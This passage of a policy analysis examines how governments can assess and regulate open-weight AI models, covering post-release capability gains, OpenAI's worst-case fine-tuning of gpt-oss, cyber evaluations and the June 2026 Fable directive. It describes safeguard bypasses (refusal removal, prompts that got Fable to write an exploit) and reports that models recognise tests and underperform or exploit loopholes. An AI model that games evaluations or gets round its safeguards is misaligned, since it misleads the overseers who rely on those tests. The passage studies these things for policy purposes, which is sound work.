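Release can also be a competitive tactic. In an October 2022 email quoted in Willison (2026), OpenAI CEO Sam Altman told his board he wanted to publish a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run at home. He wanted to do it before Stability AI or someone else did, because he thought it would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new projects to raise money. A regulator therefore can't treat a company's decision to publish as a sign that it has judged the model safe.

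### Do developers copy the caution or the release?

In the GPT-2 case, people copied both OpenAI's openness and its restraint. Those who followed its staged approach had seen it hold something back and explain why, an example that unrestricted publication would not have set. Zhang credited OpenAI's earlier openness with inspiring other researchers to publish, and feared that withholding GPT-2 would reverse the trend. Both responses fit Bostrom's view that early openness can become a lasting norm.

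With MCP, developers were much quicker to copy what made their products work than what made them secure. A server without authentication works normally until someone abuses it, so its owner gets no early warning that authentication is missing. Documentation has a similar problem. OpenAI published GPT-2 with a model card, a short description of a model's uses and weaknesses. Such cards are now common, but they can omit what a regulator most wants to know, such as what data the model learned from.

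Safe practice spreads more reliably when it is part of what makes a tool useful, as with Inspect, whose users already want good tests. When safety takes extra work, publishers can at least make it the default. If the first MCP servers had refused unknown callers by default, those whose owners never changed the settings would have been safe, and fewer would have needed fixing under a later law.

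## How well can the risk be judged before release?

Delaying release is worthwhile only if testing can reveal a danger. Tools such as Inspect make tests easier to run and compare, but an ordinary test shows only the minimum a model can do, because other people may later find ways to make the same weights do more.

### Gains after release

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to measure how much a model can be improved after its original training. They reviewed techniques for doing this and compared them by compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more computing the original training would have needed to reach the same performance without the technique. A gain of 10 means that the technique improves performance on the tasks tested as much as a tenfold larger training run would.

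| Technique | Gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | More than 20 | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting a model to reason step by step | More than 9 | None | 10 times higher |
| Training a second model to pick the best of 100 answers to a maths problem | More than 26 | About 0.05% | 200 times higher |
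| Agent software that tries out code, tests it and learns from failures | More than 10 | None | About 80 times higher |

Most of the techniques had a gain above 5. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01 per cent. Davidson and colleagues estimated that the computing to train GPT-4 cost about $50 million, which few organisations could afford. Fine-tuning at those rates would cost less than $500,000, and sometimes less than $5,000, so many more people can afford to improve a leading model than to build one.

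These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues took them from other researchers' results, and most of the gains apply to one kind of task. Developers now build many of these techniques into their models before release, so the 2023 figures can't show how much outsiders could still add.

More recent results suggest that letting a model work for longer could add a good deal to its capabilities. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could complete about half of the hacking tasks that take a human expert 3.1 hours. When researchers reran its failures with a larger budget of 10 million tokens, that task length rose to 10.5 hours, though part of the gain may come from the second attempt rather than the budget. Z.AI's own figures for GLM-5.3, which Cornelißen (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3*, show a smaller effect. The model scored 105 on a test of exploiting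 software flaws with a two-hour limit, and 130 with six hours.

Davidson and colleagues suggested allowing for such gains with a safety buffer, so that protective measures apply below the level of capability people consider dangerous. Suppose a regulator decides that a model able to complete ten-hour hacking tasks is too dangerous to publish. GPT-5.3 Codex would be below that limit on the first result and above it on the second. With a fourfold buffer, the limit would be 2.5 hours, and the model would be above it on either result. But a buffer also holds back some models that would never have become dangerous.

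Open release needs a larger buffer than hosting does, because the buffer has to cover every technique that anyone discovers while people still use the weights.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

A developer can reduce uncertainty about a model's risks by trying to make the model dangerous before releasing it. OpenAI did this in 2025 with gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) explains that developers had usually estimated misuse by counting how often a model refused unsafe requests, and cites Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 as examples. Such a count covers only the released version of the model, which an attacker can modify.

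The OpenAI team asked how capable gpt-oss was compared with existing models, and how much more capable a skilled attacker could make it. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise and at least a million dollars for computing, but could not build such a model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero without harming its other abilities. Then they trained one version to do as well as possible in biology, using a web browser and specialist data, and another to do as well as possible in cybersecurity, using 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

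They compared the results with three Chinese open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had already rated o3 below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

In biology, the training substantially improved the model's scores, partly because the model no longer refused to answer. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on the others. On outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

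In cybersecurity, the training hardly helped. None of the models completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints, and most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75 per cent of them. An attacker searching public code on a private computer might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden on somebody else's network probably could not.

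OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach the High level, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). On most biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

This test gives much better evidence than a refusal rate, but it doesn't show the most an attacker could get from the model. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their agent software simple. They also did no further pretraining on the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. An attacker in 2027 can use later methods on the same weights. The test also relied on OpenAI's own training systems, so a regulator without comparable staff and equipment would have to trust the developer or hire someone who has them.

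Developers of larger models may need such tests even more. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the difference in a model's dangerous capability with and without safeguards grows with the model's size.

### Testing the models of 2026

Governments have published test results for the leading open-weight models of 2026 within weeks of release, and in one case before release. The main US tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST.

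| Model | Weights published | Published government result |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June | 8 July, by CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | Planned for the end of July | 23 July, by CAISI and AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | 28 August | 17 September, by CAISI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November | 8 December, by AISI |

Only the Kimi K3 result, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), came out while the developer could still keep the weights private. The other three results came too late to prevent release, though they could still help people prepare for misuse.

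Delaying a release may achieve little, as the case of GLM-5.3 shows. Z.AI introduced the model on 14 August but held back the weights, saying that the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned and needed more protection. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying a release. The company said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks, but only the training is part of the weights.

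Two weeks later Z.AI published the weights. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues report that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI and has a commercial interest in closed models. But their finding fits what independent researchers have found about other open-weight models, and it suggests that the delay did little to stop misuse of the published weights.

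### Small steps and a rising total

OpenAI's second argument for releasing gpt-oss was that its marginal risk was small, meaning it added little to what people could already do. Marginal risk depends on what the model is compared with, and Tse and colleagues note that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools.

Estimates of a model's marginal risk depend heavily on which models it is compared with, as recent scores on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, show. By Z.AI's figures, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4 per cent and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent. Between those two releases, NIST scored Kimi K3 at 32 per cent. The testers may have used different settings, so small differences mean little. GLM-5.3 was a large advance on Kimi K3 but still well behind the leading US models, which averaged 76.2 per cent in July, according to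 *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). A developer that compared GLM-5.3 with those closed models could call its marginal risk zero.

Comparing an open model's risk with that of closed models is fair only if attackers could get the closed models' full abilities. Fasano and colleagues say that the techniques that worked on GLM-5.3 failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. For its biology comparison, OpenAI used a version of o3 that never refused, to represent the most an attacker could get by tricking the hosted model. If real attackers get less than that, the comparison understates the risk of an open release.

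Even when everyone agrees on the comparison, judging releases by marginal risk can miss danger that builds up over time, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best public model scores 30 on a test of dangerous capability, that catastrophe becomes possible at 60, and that a rule allows any release that adds no more than 5 points. Six releases could each obey the rule and together raise the score to 60. If the rule also required a review of any model more than 15 points above the level at the start of the year, the fourth 5-point release that year would trigger one.

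Wallace and colleagues warned of this and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well. Tse and colleagues also want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically. However, they recommend the most intensive testing for open-weight models that exceed the best closed models, standard testing for those that match them, and lighter measures for those well below. So a model that needed intensive testing last year may need only light testing this year because closed models have advanced, even though its ability to help an attacker hasn't changed. Lighter testing makes sense only if defences have improved in the meantime, a factor that Tse and colleagues include in their general method for setting limits.

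### How far open-weight models trail

Regulators can also judge risk in advance from the lag between closed and open models. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

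AISI gave open and closed models the same tasks, matched each open model with a closed one that performed about as well, and counted the months between their releases. One set of 70 short tasks tested particular skills, at levels ranging from that of a technically minded beginner to that of an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task. The open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, also open, matched Opus 4.5, which had come out five months before it.

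AISI also tested models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One range has about 20 computers and requires 32 steps, which take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models.

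The estimate probably overstates the gap slightly, because AISI made no special effort to draw out the open models' full abilities. The tests also covered only cyber skills, included just eight short tasks at expert level, and used simulated networks with no active defenders. Still, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) likewise found the model's cyber skills comparable to those of Opus 4.6, and its overall capabilities comparable to those of GPT-5.2 from the previous December.

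In July AISI could not tell whether open-weight models would match the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made that spring. Five months later, its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gave a partial answer. On three new ranges with stronger defences, a model whose weights were released in November performed about as well as a closed model from June. AISI concluded that the gap between open and closed models had broadly held while the capabilities available to everyone had risen.

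A model's risk also depends on how much it costs to run. A long attack run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 70 times, although it got less far each time. Two models with similar average scores can therefore differ in how much harm someone can afford to do with them.

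### Using the warning

A regulator that tests the best closed models can use the time before open models catch up to warn hospitals and power companies, pay for urgent repairs and decide whether it needs a rule about release. Anthropic did something similar privately in April 2026, when it gave trusted defenders early access to Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues say the defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Less than five months later, Z.AI published GLM-5.3, which could also build complete attacks without human help.

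The time available to act is shorter than the lag. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 within 22 days of the model's release. If officials need as long to assess a closed model and another month to write guidance, a five-month lag leaves everyone else a little over three months to act. The warning therefore mainly helps a government that already has the powers it needs.

Officials could get more warning if they saw closed models before release. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes three internal Anthropic models from August, September and November that were still unreleased in early December. The November model scored well above Anthropic's best public model. By early December, a regulator with access to the August model would have had more than three extra months to prepare.

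Open models can also lag behind closed models on average without lagging in every ability. By Z.AI's own figures, its open model GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 at finding software flaws, slightly ahead of the closed models Claude Fable 5 (83.8) and GPT-5.6 Sol (83.6), although it was worse than both at exploiting them. Tests of those two closed models would have given little warning of how well an open model could find flaws.

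### When good tests stop working

Tse and colleagues report that leading models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests. A model that recognises a test might behave more cautiously than it would elsewhere or perform below its ability, and either would make it look safer than it is. A model that exploits a loophole, for example by finding the answers online, looks more capable than it is. OpenAI's researchers tried to prevent this by blocking websites with solutions to their hacking puzzles, and saw no cheating.

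Access to the weights helps with the first problem. Testers can retrain a model to perform as well as it can, as OpenAI did, and examine its internal workings for signs that it behaves differently when tested. This is one reason Tse and colleagues want auditors of open-weight models to have full access, but only the developer can grant it before release.

Tests can also become too easy. The forum post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that leading companies justify their releases partly by showing an upper limit on a model's risk. Failure on a hard task is some evidence of such a limit, but if a model solves every task, the test shows only the minimum it can do. AISI's hardest range can still provide evidence of an upper limit, because neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed it.

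### Training compute as a stand-in

The amount of computing used to train a model is becoming a less reliable guide to its capability. Judging models this way would be convenient, because testing them is slow and expensive, and officials could apply a limit on training compute before a model exists. Lawmakers have already written such limits into rules.

In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each to train. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes the later stages of training, and calls the disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that the largest Claude models may still have used more. A compute limit might therefore catch the strongest models but miss others that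 are nearly as capable.

Compute is a poor guide to risk partly because developers keep finding methods that need less of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a certain capability takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations this year and that better methods cut the requirement to a third each year. It will take 10²⁶ next year and about 3.3 × 10²⁵ the year after. A rule that applies only above 10²⁶ operations would cover the capability at first, but not by the third year.

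Pretraining loss avoids this problem. It measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so it reflects better methods as well as more compute. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories use it to set common limits on their progress. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf but pointed out that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns by trial and reward to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, illustrates the effect of this omission with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. He adds that, in Anthropic's view, a limit on pretraining would encourage laboratories to get more out of reinforcement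 learning.

Open release makes both measures less reliable, because other people can continue the training. If training a model took 10²⁶ operations and an outsider improves it with 1 per cent as many, the outsider uses only 10²⁴. Under a rule that applied to each training run separately, regulators would overlook the improvement. Compute can still help a regulator decide which models to examine first, as long as developers must also test models trained with little compute.

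### Judging code that nobody has trained

Everything so far concerns trained models, which testers can run. The source code for a new training method has no abilities to test until somebody supplies the data and computing power to train a model. Reading the code may reveal what the method does, but not how capable the resulting models will be.

The best available approach is to train several small models with and without the new method and estimate how much compute it saves. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a reduction in the compute needed to reach a given capability. If a method cuts the compute needed fivefold, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations now takes 2 × 10²⁵. The risk of publishing the method depends on how many more groups can afford the smaller amount, whether they have suitable data, and what they would do with the capability.

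This forecast is less certain than a test of finished weights, because a method may work differently at full scale. Davidson and colleagues found that many enhancements worked only in sufficiently large models. Agent frameworks are hard to judge for the same reason. In one of the 2023 examples, an agent framework helped GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on a coding test, although GPT-4 had taken about ten times as much computing to train.

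Releasing source code leaves one possible control in place, because users still need a lot of chips. backslashN describes a proposal called Plan A that relied on this. It would let researchers publish better training methods, on the assumption that governments would monitor every cluster of computers large enough to use them. If leading models need less computing than people thought, smaller clusters would be enough, and governments would have more clusters to find. Another commenter on the post thought secret projects would be easier than the plan had assumed, so a pause could not last as long.

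Time also affects published weights and published training code differently. People can improve published weights, but they start from a model of fixed size and knowledge. They can rerun published training code on faster chips and more data, and get a stronger model each time. A regulator assessing code therefore has to forecast what people could build with it several years later. Developers usually have the best evidence for that forecast, their own small-scale training results, and could give it to officials in confidence before they publish.

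## What can governments still do once the software is public?

In June 2026, a single letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide within hours. Anthropic could do this because it hosted both models. A government can't get a model withdrawn this way once people can download the weights.

### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and anyone could use it, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon then found prompts that got Fable to identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. The government learned of their report.

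Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* reports that on 12 June the company was ordered to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the effect "a global kill switch".

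Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the bypass could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the bypass was narrow and the flaws minor. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could produce the same exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 model and Kimi K2.7, a model from a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the order took away an ability that people could easily get elsewhere.

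On 26 June, Commerce let Anthropic restore access to Mythos for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (Fortune, 2026). Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and to tell them about serious bypasses. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

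### Is using a model an export?

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Officials can send one without first consulting the public. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce often uses such letters to restrict sales of chip technology to China, but had never issued one this broad.

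Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds two problems with the legal basis for Commerce's order. First, Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered foreign nationals from every country. Second, it treated the use of a hosted model as an export. Under US rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil counts as an export to that person's home country. But Fable users only send and receive text and never see the weights, and Commerce itself explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it.

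Commerce could reply that users can extract some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. According to the essay, this is probably not enough. Engineers can sometimes work out a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the rules don't treat giving a foreign national that version as an export of this kind. A lawsuit filed on 23 June also challenged the order.

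Rozenshtein thinks export law applies most clearly to model weights, because they are the technology itself. He notes that the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January to cover foreigners' remote use of controlled technology, apparently because existing law did not clearly cover it. The government's legal power over a hosted model is therefore uncertain, although its practical power is great.

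### Export rules and published software

A government might have a good legal claim over a model's weights while they are private, but US export regulations exempt published software. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* connects this exemption to the First Amendment's protection of free access to information, and US courts have sometimes treated code as speech. The essay suggests that Anthropic might have used the exemption too. That seems doubtful, because Anthropic had made Fable widely available without publishing it.

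The Biden administration kept the exemption in its January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences to export the weights of certain advanced closed models but excluded models whose weights were public. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the whole rule. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) attributes the exclusion to the fact that nobody can practically contain a model's global distribution once its weights are out.

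Exempting published models from export licences is sensible when many copies are already in circulation. However, the exemption also gives developers an odd incentive to publish, since a company that finds the licences burdensome could in principle avoid them that way. A government might stop the release by sending an order before publication, though the developer could argue that the exemption protects its plan to publish.

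Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that once developers have published weights, export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, published the analysis in September.

### The same order for a downloaded model

Four days after the June directive, Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.2. Hardly any of the directive's steps would have worked if American officials had tried to repeat them for that model. Z.AI is a Chinese company, and even a cooperative developer can't switch off copies on other people's computers. Nobody could have restored access only for trusted defenders, because everyone already had it. Z.AI could have published a new classifier, but attackers would not have installed it.

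Testing was the one step that became easier, because CAISI needed nobody's permission to examine GLM-5.2.

Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes a House bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading companies to shut down or slow dangerous models, and would require those companies to build the means to do so. If that duty extended to downloaded copies, no open-weight developer could comply, so the bill would in effect forbid open release. If it didn't, a company could avoid the duty by releasing its model's weights.

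### The developer's next release in Europe

Governments can still set conditions for future models, even though they can't recall those already released. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, does this for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Providers of these models must keep technical documents for regulators, give information to companies that build on the models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

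The Act exempts open-source providers from preparing the documents for regulators and the information for other companies, and those based outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there. They still need the copyright policy and the data summary. To qualify, a provider must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model, and must publish its weights together with information about its design and use. The rationale is that outsiders can learn much of what they need from the published model. This is only partly true, because they can't tell from the weights what tests the developer ran or what it found.

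The relief ends when a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can also designate models that took less computing. Providers of models with systemic risk must test them, including by attacking them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, even if they publish the weights. The Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But recalling an open-weight model might do little more than remove the provider's own files.

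Most people who modify a published model don't have these duties. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, they become providers only if the modification takes more than about a third as much computing as the original training. For a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, the limit would be 10²⁵. Someone who removes the safeguards with 1 per cent of the original computing uses only 3 × 10²³ operations, so the Act's duties for providers don't apply to them, even though they have made the model more dangerous. The limit also spares thousands of small companies that adapt models for ordinary work.

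The compute threshold can miss capable models, as Anthropic's disclosure showed. The Commission's power to designate models helps only if officials find out about a model in time. A foreign developer with no money or staff in Europe may ignore an order even when the law clearly applies to it.

### The developer's next release in Congress

Three American proposals, none of which is law, would let the government block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them and mentions no special exemption or ban for open weights, so the effect on open release depends mostly on the proposals' general rules.

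The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, deals with weights directly. It counts a model as deployed when a developer makes it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which plainly includes open release. It also lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a substantial modification, which requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. According to a summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), developers must publish information before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified model. A company that had hosted a model safely for a year therefore could not rely on its old disclosure when it published the weights. This is a good rule because publishing the weights changes the risks.

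The bill's approach to marginal risk is unusual because it excludes information that people can already get in similar form only if it's available from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore probably couldn't excuse a dangerous release by pointing to an equally dangerous model that someone else had published, which would help stop risk from building up with each release.

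Its coverage is less convincing. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer. Officials could raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it, even as training becomes more efficient. Only developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must write a safety framework and pay for yearly audits. A company could train a leading model for a few hundred million dollars, publish the weights and stay below the spending limit.

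Hashim and colleagues describe a revised version of the FRONTIER Act as the least prescriptive of the three proposals, with no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This is potentially the strongest power over open weights, because a refusal would keep them private. It would also heavily burden honest developers, who would have to wait for approval while foreign competitors published their models.

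The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally, so officials could discover a danger well before a release. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes emergency powers to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, but doesn't mention open weights. Such an order could stop a company from running or distributing a model, but copies already downloaded would keep working. Most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If open-weight models keep improving at their current pace, anyone will be able to download the equivalent of today's best closed models long before then.

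### Download sites

A law could require sites such as Hugging Face to remove models that officials judge dangerous, or to check the identity of people who download the most capable models. It could also require them to notify earlier downloaders of a serious flaw. These notices would cost little and would help honest users, many of whom would otherwise never hear about a correction.

Removing a model from download sites works poorly against people determined to get it. At one byte per weight, a trillion-parameter model fills a terabyte, which someone with a one-gigabit connection can download in about two hours and fifteen minutes. Anthropic took hours to switch Fable off, so a site that obeyed a government order as quickly might still be too late, and officials would usually need weeks of testing before issuing the order. People who have downloaded the model can then share it directly or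 through foreign sites. A site can automatically recognise an exact copy of a banned file, but changing a single weight defeats the simplest version of that check.

Identity checks would affect everyone. Another Just Security article, on export controls for open models, argues that they would destroy the core of open access and do little to prevent domestic misuse. The checks would be easier to justify for a few highly capable models than for the many small ones that students and researchers use.

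### Cloud hosts

A trillion-parameter model needs thirteen H100 chips, which would cost about $325,000 at early-2025 prices, so many users rent chips or pay a company to run the model for them. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Truth on the Market, 2026) argues that companies that provide access to models are often best placed to deal with misuse. The International Center for Law & Economics, the think tank behind Truth on the Market, likewise emphasises cloud services, identity systems and monitoring tools.

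Governments can require companies that host AI models to know their customers, keep records, screen requests and refuse to run certain models. This restores much of the control that Anthropic had in June, because a host can add a classifier or close an account in minutes. These rules don't affect people who own enough chips to run the model themselves, rent chips abroad or use a model small enough to run on a laptop.

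Hosts that rent out chips can therefore stop much more misuse when a model is too large to run on ordinary computers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people want to misuse an open model and 900 of them must rent chips from law-abiding hosts. If the hosts catch two-thirds of those 900, they stop 600 people. If a later model with the same abilities runs on ordinary computers and only 90 people need to rent chips, hosts that catch the same share stop 60.

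A hospital may choose an open model to keep its patients' records away from an AI company, and would lose that benefit if a host had to inspect every request. A company that only rents out chips may not know which model a customer is running, and can't find out without looking into the customer's work.

Governments could also act against companies that host models from certain countries. Lawfare describes a proposal to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models and reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called sanctions "on the table". An American host facing open-ended liability would probably drop those models for everyone, including the researchers who test them for flaws.

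### Businesses that use the software

Regulators' existing powers are strongest over businesses. They already inspect hospitals, banks and airlines, and can require them to test an AI system, keep records, have a person check its decisions and stop using it if it proves unsafe. A law can cover a specific use, such as diagnosing patients, without defining AGI.

The EU's AI Act partly follows this approach. It generally exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless their use is high-risk or prohibited, or the Act requires their makers to tell people that they are dealing with AI. A company that sells a high-risk medical system must therefore comply even if it built the system from free software.

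Such a company needs information from its component suppliers. The Act normally requires a written agreement covering this information, but exempts publishers of free and open-source tools other than general-purpose models. So a volunteer who publishes an agent framework doesn't have to sign contracts with every medical company that uses it. But each company then has to find out for itself how the framework behaves, which small companies may struggle to do.

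Businesses that break the law anyway are little affected, and so are private individuals. Inspections are therefore most useful against accidents and careless use.

### Chips

A government can restrict sales of advanced chips or require the owners of large computing clusters to report the clusters' purpose. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that well-designed export controls delay China's ability to train and use frontier AI. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) agrees that controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, but notes that more efficient methods let developers do more with fewer chips. It cites DeepSeek, which published highly competitive open-weight models despite the controls.

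Both can be right, because a delay is useful even if it stops no one. Enforcement is uneven, though. Hashim and colleagues report that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress in December 2026 that he had not known that chips were being diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed.

Chip controls limit the training of future models much more than the use of existing ones. Training a leading model takes far more chips than running one, so a rule aimed at giant clusters would miss someone running a model on thirteen H100s. The controls are therefore most useful when a developer has published training code but not a trained model. They also apply equally to a cancer researcher and an attacker who buy the same hardware.

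### People who cause harm

Governments can still prosecute fraud and hacking, which are crimes whatever software the criminal uses. Prosecutors don't need a definition of AI, and lawful users face no added burden. But police have to find the criminal first, perhaps in a country that won't cooperate, and punishment comes after the harm. That may be tolerable for fraud, but it is a poor way to deal with someone releasing a pathogen. Compensation also does little for victims if the person who caused a billion-dollar loss has few assets.

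A legislature could go further and make it an offence to remove a model's safeguards or to share a version without them. The law would need an exception for research, because testers remove safeguards to measure a model's worst-case risk.

Victims may want to sue the original developer instead. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. But if someone has altered an open-weight model, a court has to decide whether the original model or the alteration caused the harm. A strict rule would discourage careless releases, but it might also make developers pay for changes they couldn't prevent. Under a lenient rule, they could publish a model even if they knew its safeguards could be removed in an afternoon.

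### What would a ban involve?

In November, Lawfare published a second analysis, *Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026). It examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether a government could implement it, and how it would affect digital sovereignty, meaning a country's control over the technology it relies on.

Some bans would be easier to enforce than others. A government could fairly easily forbid domestic companies to publish the weights of models above a certain level of capability, because there are few such companies and any breach would be public. Banning foreign models from domestic sites and cloud services would involve many more companies and would leave earlier downloads in use. A ban on commercial use would mostly affect businesses that inspectors can visit. Enforcing a ban on possession would require searching private computers, which few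 democracies would accept for a file that millions of people had downloaded legally.

Brookings opposes a ban on Chinese open-weight models, arguing that it would invite retaliation and weaken American companies' incentive to innovate. It compares such a ban to US tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says raised prices. The comparison works better for competition than for safety, because copying a model can increase the danger it poses, and cars carry no similar risk.

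Washington's June directive concerned a single American company, but it caused customers in every country to lose Fable. This gives foreign governments concerned about sovereignty a good reason to want open models that nobody can switch off, though safety regulators worry about such models for that very feature. Any ban therefore needs international agreement to do much good, and little exists so far. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) examined policy in the EU, the United States, China and Britain and found no commonly adopted standard for when or how developers should release advanced models openly.

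### How much power is left?

The table scores each power against the five requirements for an open-weight model already in circulation. A score of 2 means the power largely meets the requirement, 1 means it partly does, and 0 means it hardly does. The scores are rough judgements, and those for political consent are the least certain. The last row shows a hosted model under an order like the one in June.

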